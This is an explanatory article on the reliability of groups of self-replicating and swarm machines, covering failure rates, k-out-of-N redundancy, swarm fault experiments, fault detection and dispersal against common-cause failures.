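# How groups of self-replicating machines survive the loss of individual units

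## Units, groups and the ways hardware is lost

A self-replicating machine can make a working copy of itself. The term covers a robot that digs up ore and builds a second robot from it, a spacecraft that assembles another from a kit, and a computer program that installs itself on a new computer. A group of such machines can outlast its members, much as a colony of bacteria outlasts any one bacterium. Whether it does depends on how many members it can spare, whether a single event can destroy many of them at once, and how quickly it makes new ones.

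Robots that build robots from scratch remain a proposal. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, observed that factories where robots construct other robots existed only in fiction. Most of what engineers know about how machines drop out of a group therefore comes from teams of field robots, planetary rovers, and the clusters of processors on which companies train AI models, none of which can replicate. They provide decent evidence on how units fail, but none on how well a group could replace them.

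### What counts as a unit and what counts as a loss

A unit is one member of a group: a robot, a spacecraft, or an active software agent together with the hardware it runs on. A group is a set of units that share a task. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes NASA's plan to send three small rovers to the Moon and let them divide up the exploration of a patch of ground. These rovers are three units in one group. Software is harder to count. A copy of a program stored on a disk is not a unit unless it is running. Ten agents running on one server are ten units, but all ten are lost if the server's power supply fails.

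Hardware loss is the permanent end of a unit's working life through damage, wear, lack of power or removal. Most published figures count failures, many of which can be repaired. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, gathered failures of ground robots from 13 studies of search-and-rescue and urban military work. In two of the earlier studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. A failure that is repairable in one place can be a loss in another. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots*, a 2015 paper that draws on inspection robots at the physics laboratory CERN, points out that a robot that breaks down in a hazardous site may stay there.

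A unit can also partly fail. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 computers whose operators repeatedly withdrew certain machines that still ran, but slowly. The machines worked in lockstep, so one slow machine could delay all the others.

An environment is hostile if it raises a unit's loss rate (the expected fraction of units lost per unit of time) well above its level in ordinary use, or if it puts the unit beyond the reach of repair. Hostility therefore depends on both the place and the machine. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* models the effect of the environment by letting a robot's failure rate vary with its operating conditions.

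### The hazards

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) distinguishes two ways radiation damages electronics. In single-event effects, one particle disrupts a computation or a stored value, while accumulated dose builds up with continued exposure. The damage does not always destroy the unit. For example, protons can leave a camera with defective pixels, and a spacecraft that navigates by that camera may then misjudge its position. For robots on the ground, *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) lists the remedies as shielding, hardened components, or measuring the radiation and avoiding it.

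Dust gets into mechanisms and blocks sunlight. NASA's solar-powered rover Opportunity stopped communicating on 10 June 2018 during a dust storm that covered Mars. Engineers sent more than a thousand commands to try to restore contact before giving up the following February, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019). They had designed the rover to last 90 Martian days, but it worked for almost 15 years. On Earth, dust, liquids and gases can ruin the components of robots that lack a sealed housing. *Lessons from the Field* (2026), an account of robots at an industrial accident, attributes this weakness to research platforms in particular.

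Cold and lack of power tend to occur together. Night on most of the Moon lasts about 354 hours, and surface temperatures fall toward −173 °C (Brown, 2026, *On most of the Moon, sunset begins a 354-hour night*). A solar-powered unit must heat itself through those two weeks on stored energy, but standard batteries perform badly in extreme cold (Atkinson, 2026, *NASA Develops Batteries to Power Humanity's Return to Moon*). Nights on Mars can be as cold as −135 °C (*SiGe BiCMOS Circuit Design using only PMOS and HBTs Approach*, 2024). NASA kept the electronics there in a warm box, but this doesn't protect a sensor that has to sit at the end of an arm. The Mars rover Spirit got stuck on a slope at an angle that led to its loss in the Martian winter. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as an example of the danger of relying on one robot.

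Impact is perhaps the hazard that designers can best protect against. A team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robots in caves and tunnels, rebuilt its equipment until hard falls and collisions no longer stopped a robot from perceiving its surroundings or navigating. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) records no hardware failure in the robots' computing and sensing packs during the final run, though a single run is limited evidence. Corrosion, by contrast, does its damage gradually, as water and reactive gases eat away at contacts, joints and housings until a part fails.

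Hardware fails steadily even in the sheltered conditions of a data centre. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The job was interrupted 2.3 times per day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware-related failures caused 78% of the interruptions.

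### How long a unit lasts

Engineers describe a unit's reliability by its mean time between failures, or MTBF: the average working time before a unit fails. The inverse of the MTBF is the failure rate. Suppose the failure rate never changes. In each short interval the unit then has the same small chance of failing, whatever its age, and the chance that it has survived so far shrinks by the same proportion every time. The result is exponential decay. The probability that a unit is still working after time t is

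R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

*Exponential*, a page of the engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a unit with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours. The unit's chance of surviving 100 hours is only exp(−1), or about 37%, so an MTBF is a poor guide to how long any particular unit will last. Half of all such units fail within 69 hours, and a minority of long-lived ones raise the average.

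The field robots in Carlson's thesis had a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. Even at 20 hours, a robot has only a 30% chance of completing 24 hours of continuous work without a failure. Those robots are more than twenty years old, and newer figures are hard to find. *Results of the Survey* (2017) asked robot developers what they had observed because measured failure rates were rarely available, and some developers wrongly included idle time in their answers.

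Computers fail far less often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month from IBM's AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. At a constant rate, that is a mean time between failures of 20 to 50 months, and between 55% and 79% of the machines would finish a year without a failure.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes a constant failure rate. Failure rates over a product's life usually follow a "bathtub" curve: high at first as defective units drop out, then low and flat, then high again as parts wear out. The formula fits only the flat stretch. It suits failures caused by cosmic rays, which arrive at a steady average rate, but not those caused by corrosion, fatigue or wear. *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data*, a guide from the statistics company Minitab, warns against using it for these. The formula also doesn't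 suit solar-powered units on the Moon, where the danger is small during the two-week day and severe during the two-week night.

Units also differ from one another. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job. Some of those exclusions were precautionary, but a single failure rate for the whole cluster would still have been misleading. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of such clusters, adds that systematic faults are becoming more common even in the middle of a machine's life, when most faults should be random according to the textbook curve.

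The formula describes one unit. Multiplying it to cover a group is safe only if the units fail independently, and often they do not. *Data Survivability in Networks of Mobile Robots in Urban Disaster Environments* (2012) models the failure of single robots separately from the failure of whole areas, and describes the rates for areas as especially hard to estimate.

When units fail independently, the average wait for the first failure among N identical units is the MTBF of one unit divided by N. *MCCL* (2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average, which gives an average wait of about 26 minutes. Lablup quotes a count of 419 unexpected interruptions at Meta in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Scaled in proportion to 100,000 GPUs, that is about one interruption every half hour.

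### Three meanings of survival

When losses are that frequent, "the group survived" could mean three things. Persistence, the weakest, means that at least one unit still works. Function means that enough units work to do the task. (A system that works as long as at least k of its N units do is called a k-out-of-N system.) Renewal means that the group can still replace its losses.

Suppose a group of six robots on the Moon has two diggers, two smelters and two assemblers. Any four of them can keep a landing pad clear, and building a new robot takes at least one of each type. If the smelters and assemblers are destroyed one night, the group persists because the two diggers still work. However, two robots are too few to keep the pad clear, and they cannot build more without a smelter and an assembler.

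A group can also lose either its ability to do its job or its ability to replace lost units without losing the other. If the night destroys only the two assemblers, the remaining four robots clear the pad as before and the group looks healthy, but it can no longer replace any robot it loses. If one robot of each type remains, the pad goes uncleared for a while, but the three can build a fourth.

Research on robot swarms (large groups of simple robots) mostly focuses on whether the swarm keeps functioning. *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (2021) calls a system robust if it keeps operating through faults and disturbances, and says that losing some robots should not affect overall performance. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) measures a similar property, the ability to maintain performance as the number of robots changes. Neither definition requires the swarm to produce its own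 replacements for lost robots.

Large AI training jobs show how far persistence and function can differ. In the usual design every GPU must be healthy at once, so a single failure halts the job while nearly all the hardware still works. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs and the restart time at up to 10 minutes. With a 10-minute restart, the job does useful work for 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time.

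Robot teams whose members depend less on one another cope better with losing one. Oberacker and colleagues took five robots to a wet, snowy Swiss quarry to rehearse a lunar prospecting mission. Early in the campaign, water damage disabled the only robot that could detect rocks automatically. The other four still completed 82.3% of their assigned tasks, though the human operator had to mark targets by hand. No comparable run with all five robots exists, so how much the loss reduced the team's performance is unknown. The team kept most of its function but could not replace the lost robot, since nothing in the quarry could build one.

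### Three kinds of replication

Renewal requires replication, and people use that word for three quite different activities.

The most demanding form of self-replication is building a copy from raw material, which requires the machines to dig, refine, make parts and assemble them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) outlines a lunar design that exists only on paper. It would use common rock-forming minerals, recycle its chemical reagents, and run on nuclear fission so it could keep working through the long night.

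Assembling a copy from supplied parts is much easier than building one from raw material. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined roughly this in the 1940s, with a machine working in a stockroom. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, places it at the low end of a scale that has raw material at the top. The "degree of self-replication" is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of its parts, or of the most complicated part when the parts vary widely. A bacterium might score in the millions. The physical replicators built so far might score in the tens or hundreds, because their parts already contain motors and microprocessors.

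A sliding scale seems right for measuring difficulty, but survival has a sharper dividing line, because a group that needs even one part from outside can replace its losses only while deliveries continue. Many designs accept this dependence. Chirikjian suggests making structural parts on site and sending light, intricate "vitamin" components, such as computers and lasers, from Earth, and considers the dependence a safety feature. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a small spacecraft that could replicate about 70% of its own mass. How long a group of them could last would depend on the supply of the other 30%.

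Copying software onto existing hardware is by far the fastest of the three. Salpekar and colleagues divide their cluster into several replicas, each training the same model on different data. When a replica fails and restarts, its GPUs fetch the current state of the model directly from GPUs in the other replicas, within tens of seconds. Engineers designed this procedure, so it is not a case of a model copying itself. Copying software also creates no hardware. Lablup's cluster had 60 machines for training and 3 spares, so if four machines failed permanently, copying could not bring the number in training back to 60.

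### Redundancy, dispersal and replication

Redundancy gives a group more units than its task needs, so the first losses only reduce the surplus. Dispersal puts units in places that don't share the same hazards, so a single storm or power cut reaches only some of them. Replication adds new units, so the surplus can grow back instead of only shrinking.

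## Redundancy and the number of units a group can lose

Spare units help only if the survivors can do the task without the units that failed. The simplest estimate of reliability assumes that any one unit could do the whole task alone. Suppose each of N identical units has a probability p of having failed by a given time, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all N have failed is p multiplied by itself N times, so the group's reliability (the probability that it still works) is

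R = 1 − p^N

In a group of ten robots, each with an MTBF of 480 minutes, each robot has a 63% chance of failing within 480 minutes, but the chance that all ten fail in that time is only about 1%. The formula therefore gives the group a reliability of 99%, and an eleventh robot would cut the remaining risk by more than a third. By this calculation, a designer could reach any reliability by adding robots.

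The formula is sound for persistence, which requires only one working unit. It is also acceptable for tasks that robots do side by side, where each robot's work is useful on its own. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots in which one lost the link to a motion sensor and took 11 minutes to restart, while the rest carried on. In the simulations of *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026), patrolling robots also kept working through failures, and the swarm's performance was proportional to the number still working. Even for these tasks, the formula overstates the group's reliability, because a patrol that has shrunk from ten robots to one still counts as a success.

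The formula fails when a task needs several robots at once. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) considered using it for a robot swarm but rejected it because some swarm behaviors arise from robots reacting to one another, which a lone robot cannot do.

### Requiring at least k of N

A better estimate comes from modeling the group as a k-out-of-N system. If units fail at a constant rate, the probability that a given unit still works at time t is r = exp(−t / MTBF).

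Pick any i of the N units. The probability that exactly those units work and all the others have failed is r^i × (1 − r)^(N − i). The number of ways to pick them is C(N, i), the number of different sets of i units in a group of N. Ten robots, for example, contain 252 different sets of five. Multiplying the two gives the probability of exactly i survivors, whichever ones they are. The group works with k survivors, or k + 1, or any number up to N, so its reliability is the sum of those probabilities:

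R(t) = Σ C(N, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(N − i), for i from k to N

With k = 1 the sum reduces to the simple formula.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield applied this to a swarm of ten small wheeled robots whose task needed at least five. They had no systematic failure data, so they used an MTBF of eight hours from Carlson's early work on field robots. The formula then gives a reliability of about 0.995 at 100 minutes, 0.92 at 200 minutes and 0.29 at 480 minutes. The simple formula gave 0.99 at 480 minutes. The whole difference comes from needing five robots instead of one, since on average only 3.7 of the ten are still working after eight hours.

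Redundancy still works well in this model as long as k, the number of robots the task needs, stays fixed. Twenty robots of the same kind, with k still at five, would have a reliability of 0.91 at 480 minutes.

The formula still assumes that units fail independently, but a rare shared fault can outweigh the benefit of extensive redundancy. In an example from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a robot fleet's availability falls from 0.9995 to below 0.999 if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a common-cause failure.

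Long missions also draw on the supply of spares repeatedly. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) considers drones that hand over their work to a spare. If a spare is available 99% of the time, a mission with 69 handovers has only an even chance of completing them all. The missions in the experiments needed between 6 and 52 handovers. The paper proposes stocking enough spares for the worst case, when many drones need replacing together, instead of for the average.

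Adding robots can also stop improving a group's chance of success. *Ontology-Driven Robotic Specification Synthesis* (2026) models robots that stack blocks within a fixed resource limit. One robot succeeded in 72% of simulated trials, and additional robots raised this to 93%. A fourth robot didn't raise the success rate further because there were only three blocks, and robots used energy while waiting for one another to place blocks.

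The same work compares adding robots with duplicating parts inside a robot. Suppose a robot needs a working camera and a working motor, and each has a 90% chance of surviving the mission. One robot then has an 81% chance of still working at the end. With two such robots, the chance that at least one still works is 96%. A single robot with two cameras and two motors has a 98% chance. Duplicating parts is more reliable here because two separate robots both fail if one loses its camera and the other its motor, even though they still have one working camera and one working motor between them. A group that could move parts from one robot to another would gain the same advantage. But spare parts don't help when a whole robot is lost, for example by falling into a crater. NASA's CADRE mission uses three simple, identical rovers and a base station instead of building more redundancy into each rover.

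### Partial failure

These formulas all treat a unit as either working or gone, but a unit that has partly failed can do more damage than one that has failed completely.

Winfield and Nembrini studied how faults in individual robots would affect a swarm that stays together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours, and turns round when it seems to be losing touch with the others. The swarm moves towards a beacon and surrounds it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults, from a failed motor to a total loss of power, and considered what each would do to five swarm behaviours if it struck one robot or a few. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but was still in radio contact.

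A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works hinders a swarm more than one that loses all power. It still counts as a member of the swarm, so its neighbours try to stay in radio contact with it, which holds them back. A robot without power stops transmitting, and the others drive around it as they would any obstacle.

To see what this does to the best size for a swarm, they wrote a formula with three states for each robot: working, anchored or dead. If p₁ is the probability that a robot has become an anchor and p₆ the probability that it is completely dead, then

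R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

The first term is the probability that no robot is an anchor. The second removes the case in which every robot is dead. Adding a robot makes it less likely that all are dead but also adds a potential anchor. With p₆ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.001, reliability peaks between three and four robots. At 100 robots it is down to about 90%, even though only one robot in a thousand becomes an anchor.

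Winfield and Nembrini presented this result with a warning. The formula assumes that a single anchor always defeats the swarm, but their simulations suggested that a swarm could sometimes pull free. It also assumes that one working robot is enough, which they had already dismissed as unrealistic. They concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for robustness, and that much of this robustness requires no special effort by the designer. Winfield took a harsher view after tests with real robots.

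### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield's trials used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots designed for teaching, which had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense only whether it was in the beacon's light or in another robot's shadow, not where the beacon was. A robot turned towards the centre of the group whenever it had gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid another, which kept the group together. Robots in the light kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than those in shadow. This difference made the whole group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, but the drift needed at least five robots.

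Bjerknes and Winfield considered three ways a robot could fail. It could stop working completely and become an obstacle. Its infrared sensors could fail, and it might then wander off, leaving the swarm with one fewer member. Or its motors could fail while it kept sending infrared signals, so that it would anchor the swarm.

The self-repair time is how long the swarm took to get clear of failed robots. Despite the name, the swarm doesn't repair the failed robots but leaves them behind. The time runs from when a failed robot's motors stopped until the last of the other robots escaped the failed robot's influence. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to pass a failed robot that did not slow it down. Each mean comes from ten runs.

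| Failure | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors and live signals | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors and live signals | 1279 s | not given |

Dead robots made little difference to the escape time. One dead robot added 59 seconds, which is well within the variation between runs, so ten runs are too few to tell whether it had any effect. But one anchor made the escape take more than two and a half times as long as the baseline, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

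The table understates the effect of two anchors because its mean escape time leaves out runs in which the swarm never got away. The swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Even in those six, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two broken ones, so two faults could cost the swarm up to five of its ten robots.

### Why a larger swarm was less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield argued that a swarm of 40 would tolerate faults less well than a swarm of ten. Their argument depends on how the escape time grows.

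A swarm of N robots packed at a constant density covers an area proportional to N, so its diameter is proportional to √N. A robot may fail anywhere in the group, and on average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave it behind. The distance to cover therefore grows as √N. Larger swarms of this kind also move more slowly, at a speed proportional to 1/√N. Time is distance divided by speed, and √N divided by 1/√N is N. The escape time is therefore proportional to the number of robots. Ten robots needed 879 seconds to escape one anchor, which gives

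self-repair time = 87.9 × N seconds

Larger swarms also have more failures per minute. A swarm of 40 has four times as many robots that could fail as a swarm of ten and takes four times as long to escape, so the expected number of new failures during one escape is about sixteen times as high.

What remains is the number of failures the swarm can stand. One anchor in ten had always been survivable and two often had not, so Bjerknes and Winfield set k at 90% of N. The number of tolerable failures then grows only in proportion to N, while the expected number grows roughly with its square. Putting k = 0.9N and the self-repair time into the k-out-of-N formula, with an MTBF of eight hours, gives the following:

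| Robots | Self-repair time | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |

Reliability here means the probability that at most a tenth of the robots fail within one self-repair time. Above about 35 robots, more are expected to fail in that time than the swarm can tolerate. A swarm of 100 would almost certainly fail before it escaped its first broken robot.

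More reliable robots raise the limit on swarm size but don't remove it. When Bjerknes and Winfield tripled the robots' mean time between failures to 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grew from 20 robots to 70.

The model may not apply well to other groups, because several of its assumptions are specific to the beacon task. Larger swarms are slower because of the particular way these robots move. The swarm has to travel as one roughly circular body, so it cannot split up to go round an obstacle. The model includes only anchoring failures, although most real faults would be of other kinds. The 90% threshold and the constant of 87.9 come from trials with ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged that the threshold might not hold for larger swarms.

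The model predicts low reliability for large swarms mostly because it assumes that partially failed robots act as anchors. If every failed robot were completely dead, the trials would suggest an escape time of 38.7 seconds per robot and a tolerance of at least 20%, since the swarm always recovered from two dead robots in ten. With those values, the same formula gives a swarm of 40 a reliability above 0.999.

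Bjerknes and Winfield argued in their defence that one counterexample is enough to refute the belief that swarms are robust by nature. That is fair, but one counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. Later simulations suggest that the beacon task is not an isolated case. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) simulated robots that move together like locusts and use a different rule for keeping their distance. When some robots were stuck in place, the healthy ones clustered around them, and larger swarms appeared to suffer more than smaller ones from the same percentage of stuck robots.

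### Finding the faulty units

Both Winfield papers propose an "immune response" in which robots recognise faulty neighbours and isolate them. According to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), most swarm research has instead relied on passive tolerance, in which the swarm carries on with fewer robots or replaces the failed ones without pausing. Intermittent faults are especially hard to detect because a robot may look healthy when another checks it. A central monitor detects these faults well but creates a single point of failure, so the paper proposes that robots monitor one another within a hierarchy they organise themselves.

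The value of detection depends on how many faults it catches. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the rate of uncontrolled crashes:

crash rate ≈ fault rate × (1 − share of faults caught) + failure rate of the monitor's hardware

A monitor that catches 99% of faults cuts the first term to a hundredth of its value. Beyond some point, better detection barely helps, because most of the remaining failures come from the monitor itself breaking down.

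The antibody population model in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) is the most literal version of an immune response. It is designed to detect gradual wear, such as dirt building up in a motor. Earlier swarm research mostly focused on sudden breakdowns, although gradual wear is a common cause of failure in the field.

Each robot records its behaviour in five-second snippets. A snippet about the motors contains the robot's speed, rate of turning and power use. These snippets play the part of antibodies, and each one has a score that rises or falls:

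change in score = c × [match with own recent behaviour × (1 + k₃ × best match with known faults) − k₁ × total match with other robots] − k₂

Here c, k₁, k₂ and k₃ are constants that set the strength of each effect. A snippet gains points if the robot keeps behaving that way and loses points if other robots behave that way too. When the score passes 1, the swarm treats the robot as faulty. The swarm can therefore detect persistent, unusual behaviour without anyone defining normal behaviour in advance. Because of the term for known faults, the swarm catches a robot sooner if its behaviour resembles an earlier fault.

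O'Keeffe tested the model on up to 20 simulated robots that collected resources and carried them to a base. Using its memory of earlier faults, the model flagged robots with worn motors for 79–86% of the time they were faulty, and its typical false-alarm rate was zero. It correctly identified whether the left motor, the right motor or both had worn out in 87% of genuine cases. Swarms that used the model to send worn robots back for repair collected 70–97% as much as they did with ideally timed detection.

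The method needs about five robots to compare, and it works poorly when most of the swarm is wearing out. Once six or more of ten robots were degrading, worn behaviour began to look normal and the model wrongly flagged more healthy robots. This is a serious limitation in a dusty place, where every motor may be clogging at once.

Detecting wear early also allows action before a robot fails. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) compared two policies in simulation. Under the predictive policy, a worn robot drove itself back to base for servicing or replacement. Under the reactive one, the swarm shut the robot down where it stood and a replacement set out from the base.

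With the antibody model triggering the alarm, the predictive policy collected at least 64% more in ten of eleven comparisons. In the other, it collected 60% less, but there five robots had to form a chain of contact back to the base, and five were already too few for that task.

But much of the predictive policy's advantage came from timing. The model tends to flag a robot while it can still do useful work, which suits a policy of sending the robot home but wastes the robot if the policy is to shut it down. When O'Keeffe gave the reactive policy the best possible timing, the gap narrowed, with the predictive policy performing between 16% worse and 50% better, again excluding the five-robot chain. Even if the two policies performed equally, the predictive one would be preferable because it keeps the hardware. The comparison assumes a base where the robots can be serviced.

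Under the reactive policy, every robot shut down in the field became an obstacle. Working robots spent longer near these wrecks because they had to steer around them, so they were more likely to fail there too, and the wrecks grew into clusters. In an arena with narrow corridors, the clusters could stop the work completely because the new robots that kept arriving could not get through. A group that replaces every lost unit may therefore still stop working if it never clears away the wrecks.

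Physical robots have shown a way to clear failed robots that block a path. Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, had three robots dig magnetic pellets from the end of a tunnel and carry them out. They placed a fourth robot, switched off, sideways across the middle of the tunnel. The working robots could not communicate and had no advance information about the fourth. Each kept a record, which faded over time, of where it had bumped into other robots. Repeated bumps in one spot suggested a robot that wasn't moving. A robot on its way out then pushed against the obstruction for a limited time before stopping.

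In 30 minutes, the robots with the pushing rule dug out nearly twice as many pellets as robots that only steered around collisions or turned back. In two of the three trials, they also left the dead robot where it was less in the way. Robots without the rule sometimes pushed the dead robot further into the tunnel by accident.

Three trials per method is a small sample, and Aina and colleagues' statistical tests checked whether the trials of each method were consistent with one another, not whether the two methods differed. Pushing also fails if the dead robot is at the far end of the tunnel. Still, the experiment qualifies the finding from the beacon trials. A completely dead robot is harmless where others have room to go round it, but not in a tunnel wide enough for only two robots.

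A moving robot that relies on cameras cannot easily tell whether a neighbour is moving or only appears to be. Shefi and colleagues borrowed a solution from locusts, which stop and start as they march. Their simulated robots paused for about 0.6 seconds, noted which neighbours were standing still, and then moved for one to two seconds. In swarms of 25 to 60 robots with 10% or 20% stuck in place, this kept the healthy robots better aligned than continuous movement did.

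Pausing slowed the swarm when few robots were faulty, because some healthy robots were always standing still. Robots that paused at the same time also mistook each other for broken ones. In tests with no faulty robots, each robot misjudged roughly 10–20% of its neighbours. When robots avoided every suspect, the swarm broke up into groups heading in different directions. Shefi and colleagues got better results by having robots avoid a suspect only half the time, at random.

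Such mistakes do more harm in designs that expel suspects permanently. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tests a swarm that removes robots it suspects of sending false information. The swarm treats estimates unusually close to its average as a possible sign of collusion, but honest robots also approach the average as they come to agree, and the swarm removed many of them. A less drastic approach is to let each robot judge itself. In *SyncSBC* (2026), robots compare their own behaviour with what the rest of the swarm seems to be doing. A robot that the experimenters had halted while the others spread out became steadily more likely to identify itself as the outlier. This approach only works if the part of the robot that makes the judgment is still working properly.

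### A few capable units or many simple ones

So far only the number of robots has changed, but a designer with a fixed budget who adds robots must also make each one cheaper. In *Split over n resource sharing problem*, Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide a fixed resource among n robots that must pass over every part of an area, as a robot vacuum cleaner does.

In their model the resource is the total floor area that the robots occupy. Splitting it among n round robots gives each one an area proportional to 1/n and a width proportional to 1/√n. A moving robot covers new ground at a rate equal to its width times its speed. Multiplying by n robots gives

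initial coverage rate ∝ n × (1/√n) × speed = √n × speed

The best number of robots then depends on how much slower smaller robots are. If small robots are as fast as large ones, coverage improves with √n, so it is best to have as many robots as possible. If speed shrinks in proportion to a robot's width, the loss of speed cancels this gain and the number of robots makes no difference. If speed shrinks in proportion to a robot's area, one large robot does best. Soma and colleagues also tested a speed that fell by a fixed amount with each additional robot, and the best number was about 417.

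They then made smaller robots less reliable, while keeping their speed the same as that of a large one. In each step of the simulation, a robot failed permanently with probability

0.1 × (1 − 1/n^α)

where a larger α makes reliability fall faster as the robots get smaller. With α = 0.01, a robot in a group of 1,000 had a failure probability of about 0.7% per step and lasted 150 steps on average. Groups of that size consistently beat a single robot, but small groups eventually fell behind it. With α = 0.1, the failure probability rose to 5% and the average life dropped to 20 steps. The single robot then overtook groups of every size.

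This comparison favours the single robot because the formula gives it a failure probability of exactly zero. In practice, a lone robot also breaks down eventually, and coverage then stops altogether. The task also favours large groups, because robots cover ground side by side and the model therefore has no threshold k below which the survivors become useless. Soma and colleagues also left out partial failure, so a failed robot stopped contributing entirely.

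A designer can also mix the two kinds. *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* (2025) models a team that maps hazards with cheap, disposable explorers and expensive, well-equipped robots. The explorers have a 10% chance of malfunctioning at each step and the expensive robots 1%. On a route of 15 steps, an expensive robot has an 86% chance of finishing without a malfunction and an explorer 21%. A mobile base carries the robots to the site and gives each its own patch of ground, so none has to communicate with another or wait for it. The team can therefore tolerate explorers that mostly break down on the way. A team of 15 halved the uncertainty in its map about 68% faster than a team of three.

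## Dispersal and events that destroy many units at once

Spare units do little against a fire, flood or power cut that reaches every unit in the same place.

Suppose a group has five units. In any year, each unit has a 10% chance of failing permanently by itself, and each site has a 1% chance of an event that destroys everything there. If the sites were perfectly safe, the chance of losing all five units in a year would be 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. With all five at one site, it is

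0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.01

Here 0.01 is the chance that the site is destroyed, and the rest is the chance that the site survives but all five units fail. Almost all the risk comes from the site being destroyed, so five more units there would remove less than a thousandth of the risk.

Now give each unit a site of its own. A unit's chance of loss is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.109, and the chance of losing all five is

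0.109^5 ≈ 0.000015

Dispersing the same number of units makes total loss about 650 times less likely. Much of the gain comes from the second site, since placing three units at one site and two at another already lowers the chance of total loss to about 0.0002. One unit at each of three sites, with a chance of 0.0013, is safer than any number of units at a single site.

This gain is only in persistence. Each unit still has a 10.9% chance of loss, so dispersal saves no units on average and only makes their losses less likely to coincide. Even if the units can work together from separate sites, dispersal cuts the yearly chance of failure only from 1.8% to 1.1% for a task that needs three of them. For a task that needs four, the chance rises slightly, from 9.1% to 9.5%, because a disaster is more likely to hit at least one of five sites than a single site.

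### The beta-factor model

Engineers call the loss of several units through one shared cause a common-cause failure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) limits the term to failures that happen at nearly the same time and result directly from the shared cause. This definition excludes a chain reaction in which one unit's failure causes the next.

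In the university course slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the "coupling factor", which is whatever the units have in common that exposes them all to that cause. In a flood, the coupling factor is location. Other coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff and design, so identical robots at five distant sites can still have the same flaw.

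The most widely used way to put shared failures into a calculation is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a unit's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the fraction of failures that are shared, and the model assumes that a shared failure disables every unit in the group. If one unit has a small probability p of failing in some period, the probability that all N units fail is approximately

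βp + ((1 − β)p)^N

Adding units shrinks only the term with the exponent. With p = 10% and β = 5%, two units have a 1.4% chance of failing together, three have 0.59%, and both five and a hundred have 0.50%. A group of any size is at most 1/β times less likely to fail than a single unit, or 20 times here. The five units at one site had a β of about 9%, because one percentage point of each unit's 10.9% chance of loss came from the site.

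Estimates of β often rest on judgment. The international safety standard IEC 61508 includes a 37-question checklist that yields a β of 0.5–5% for the logic units of industrial safety systems and 1–10% for their sensors and the devices that carry out the safety action. Rausand and Lundteigen list several criticisms of the checklist, including that its scores seem arbitrary. Robots that face the same storm or freezing night could have a much higher β than this equipment.

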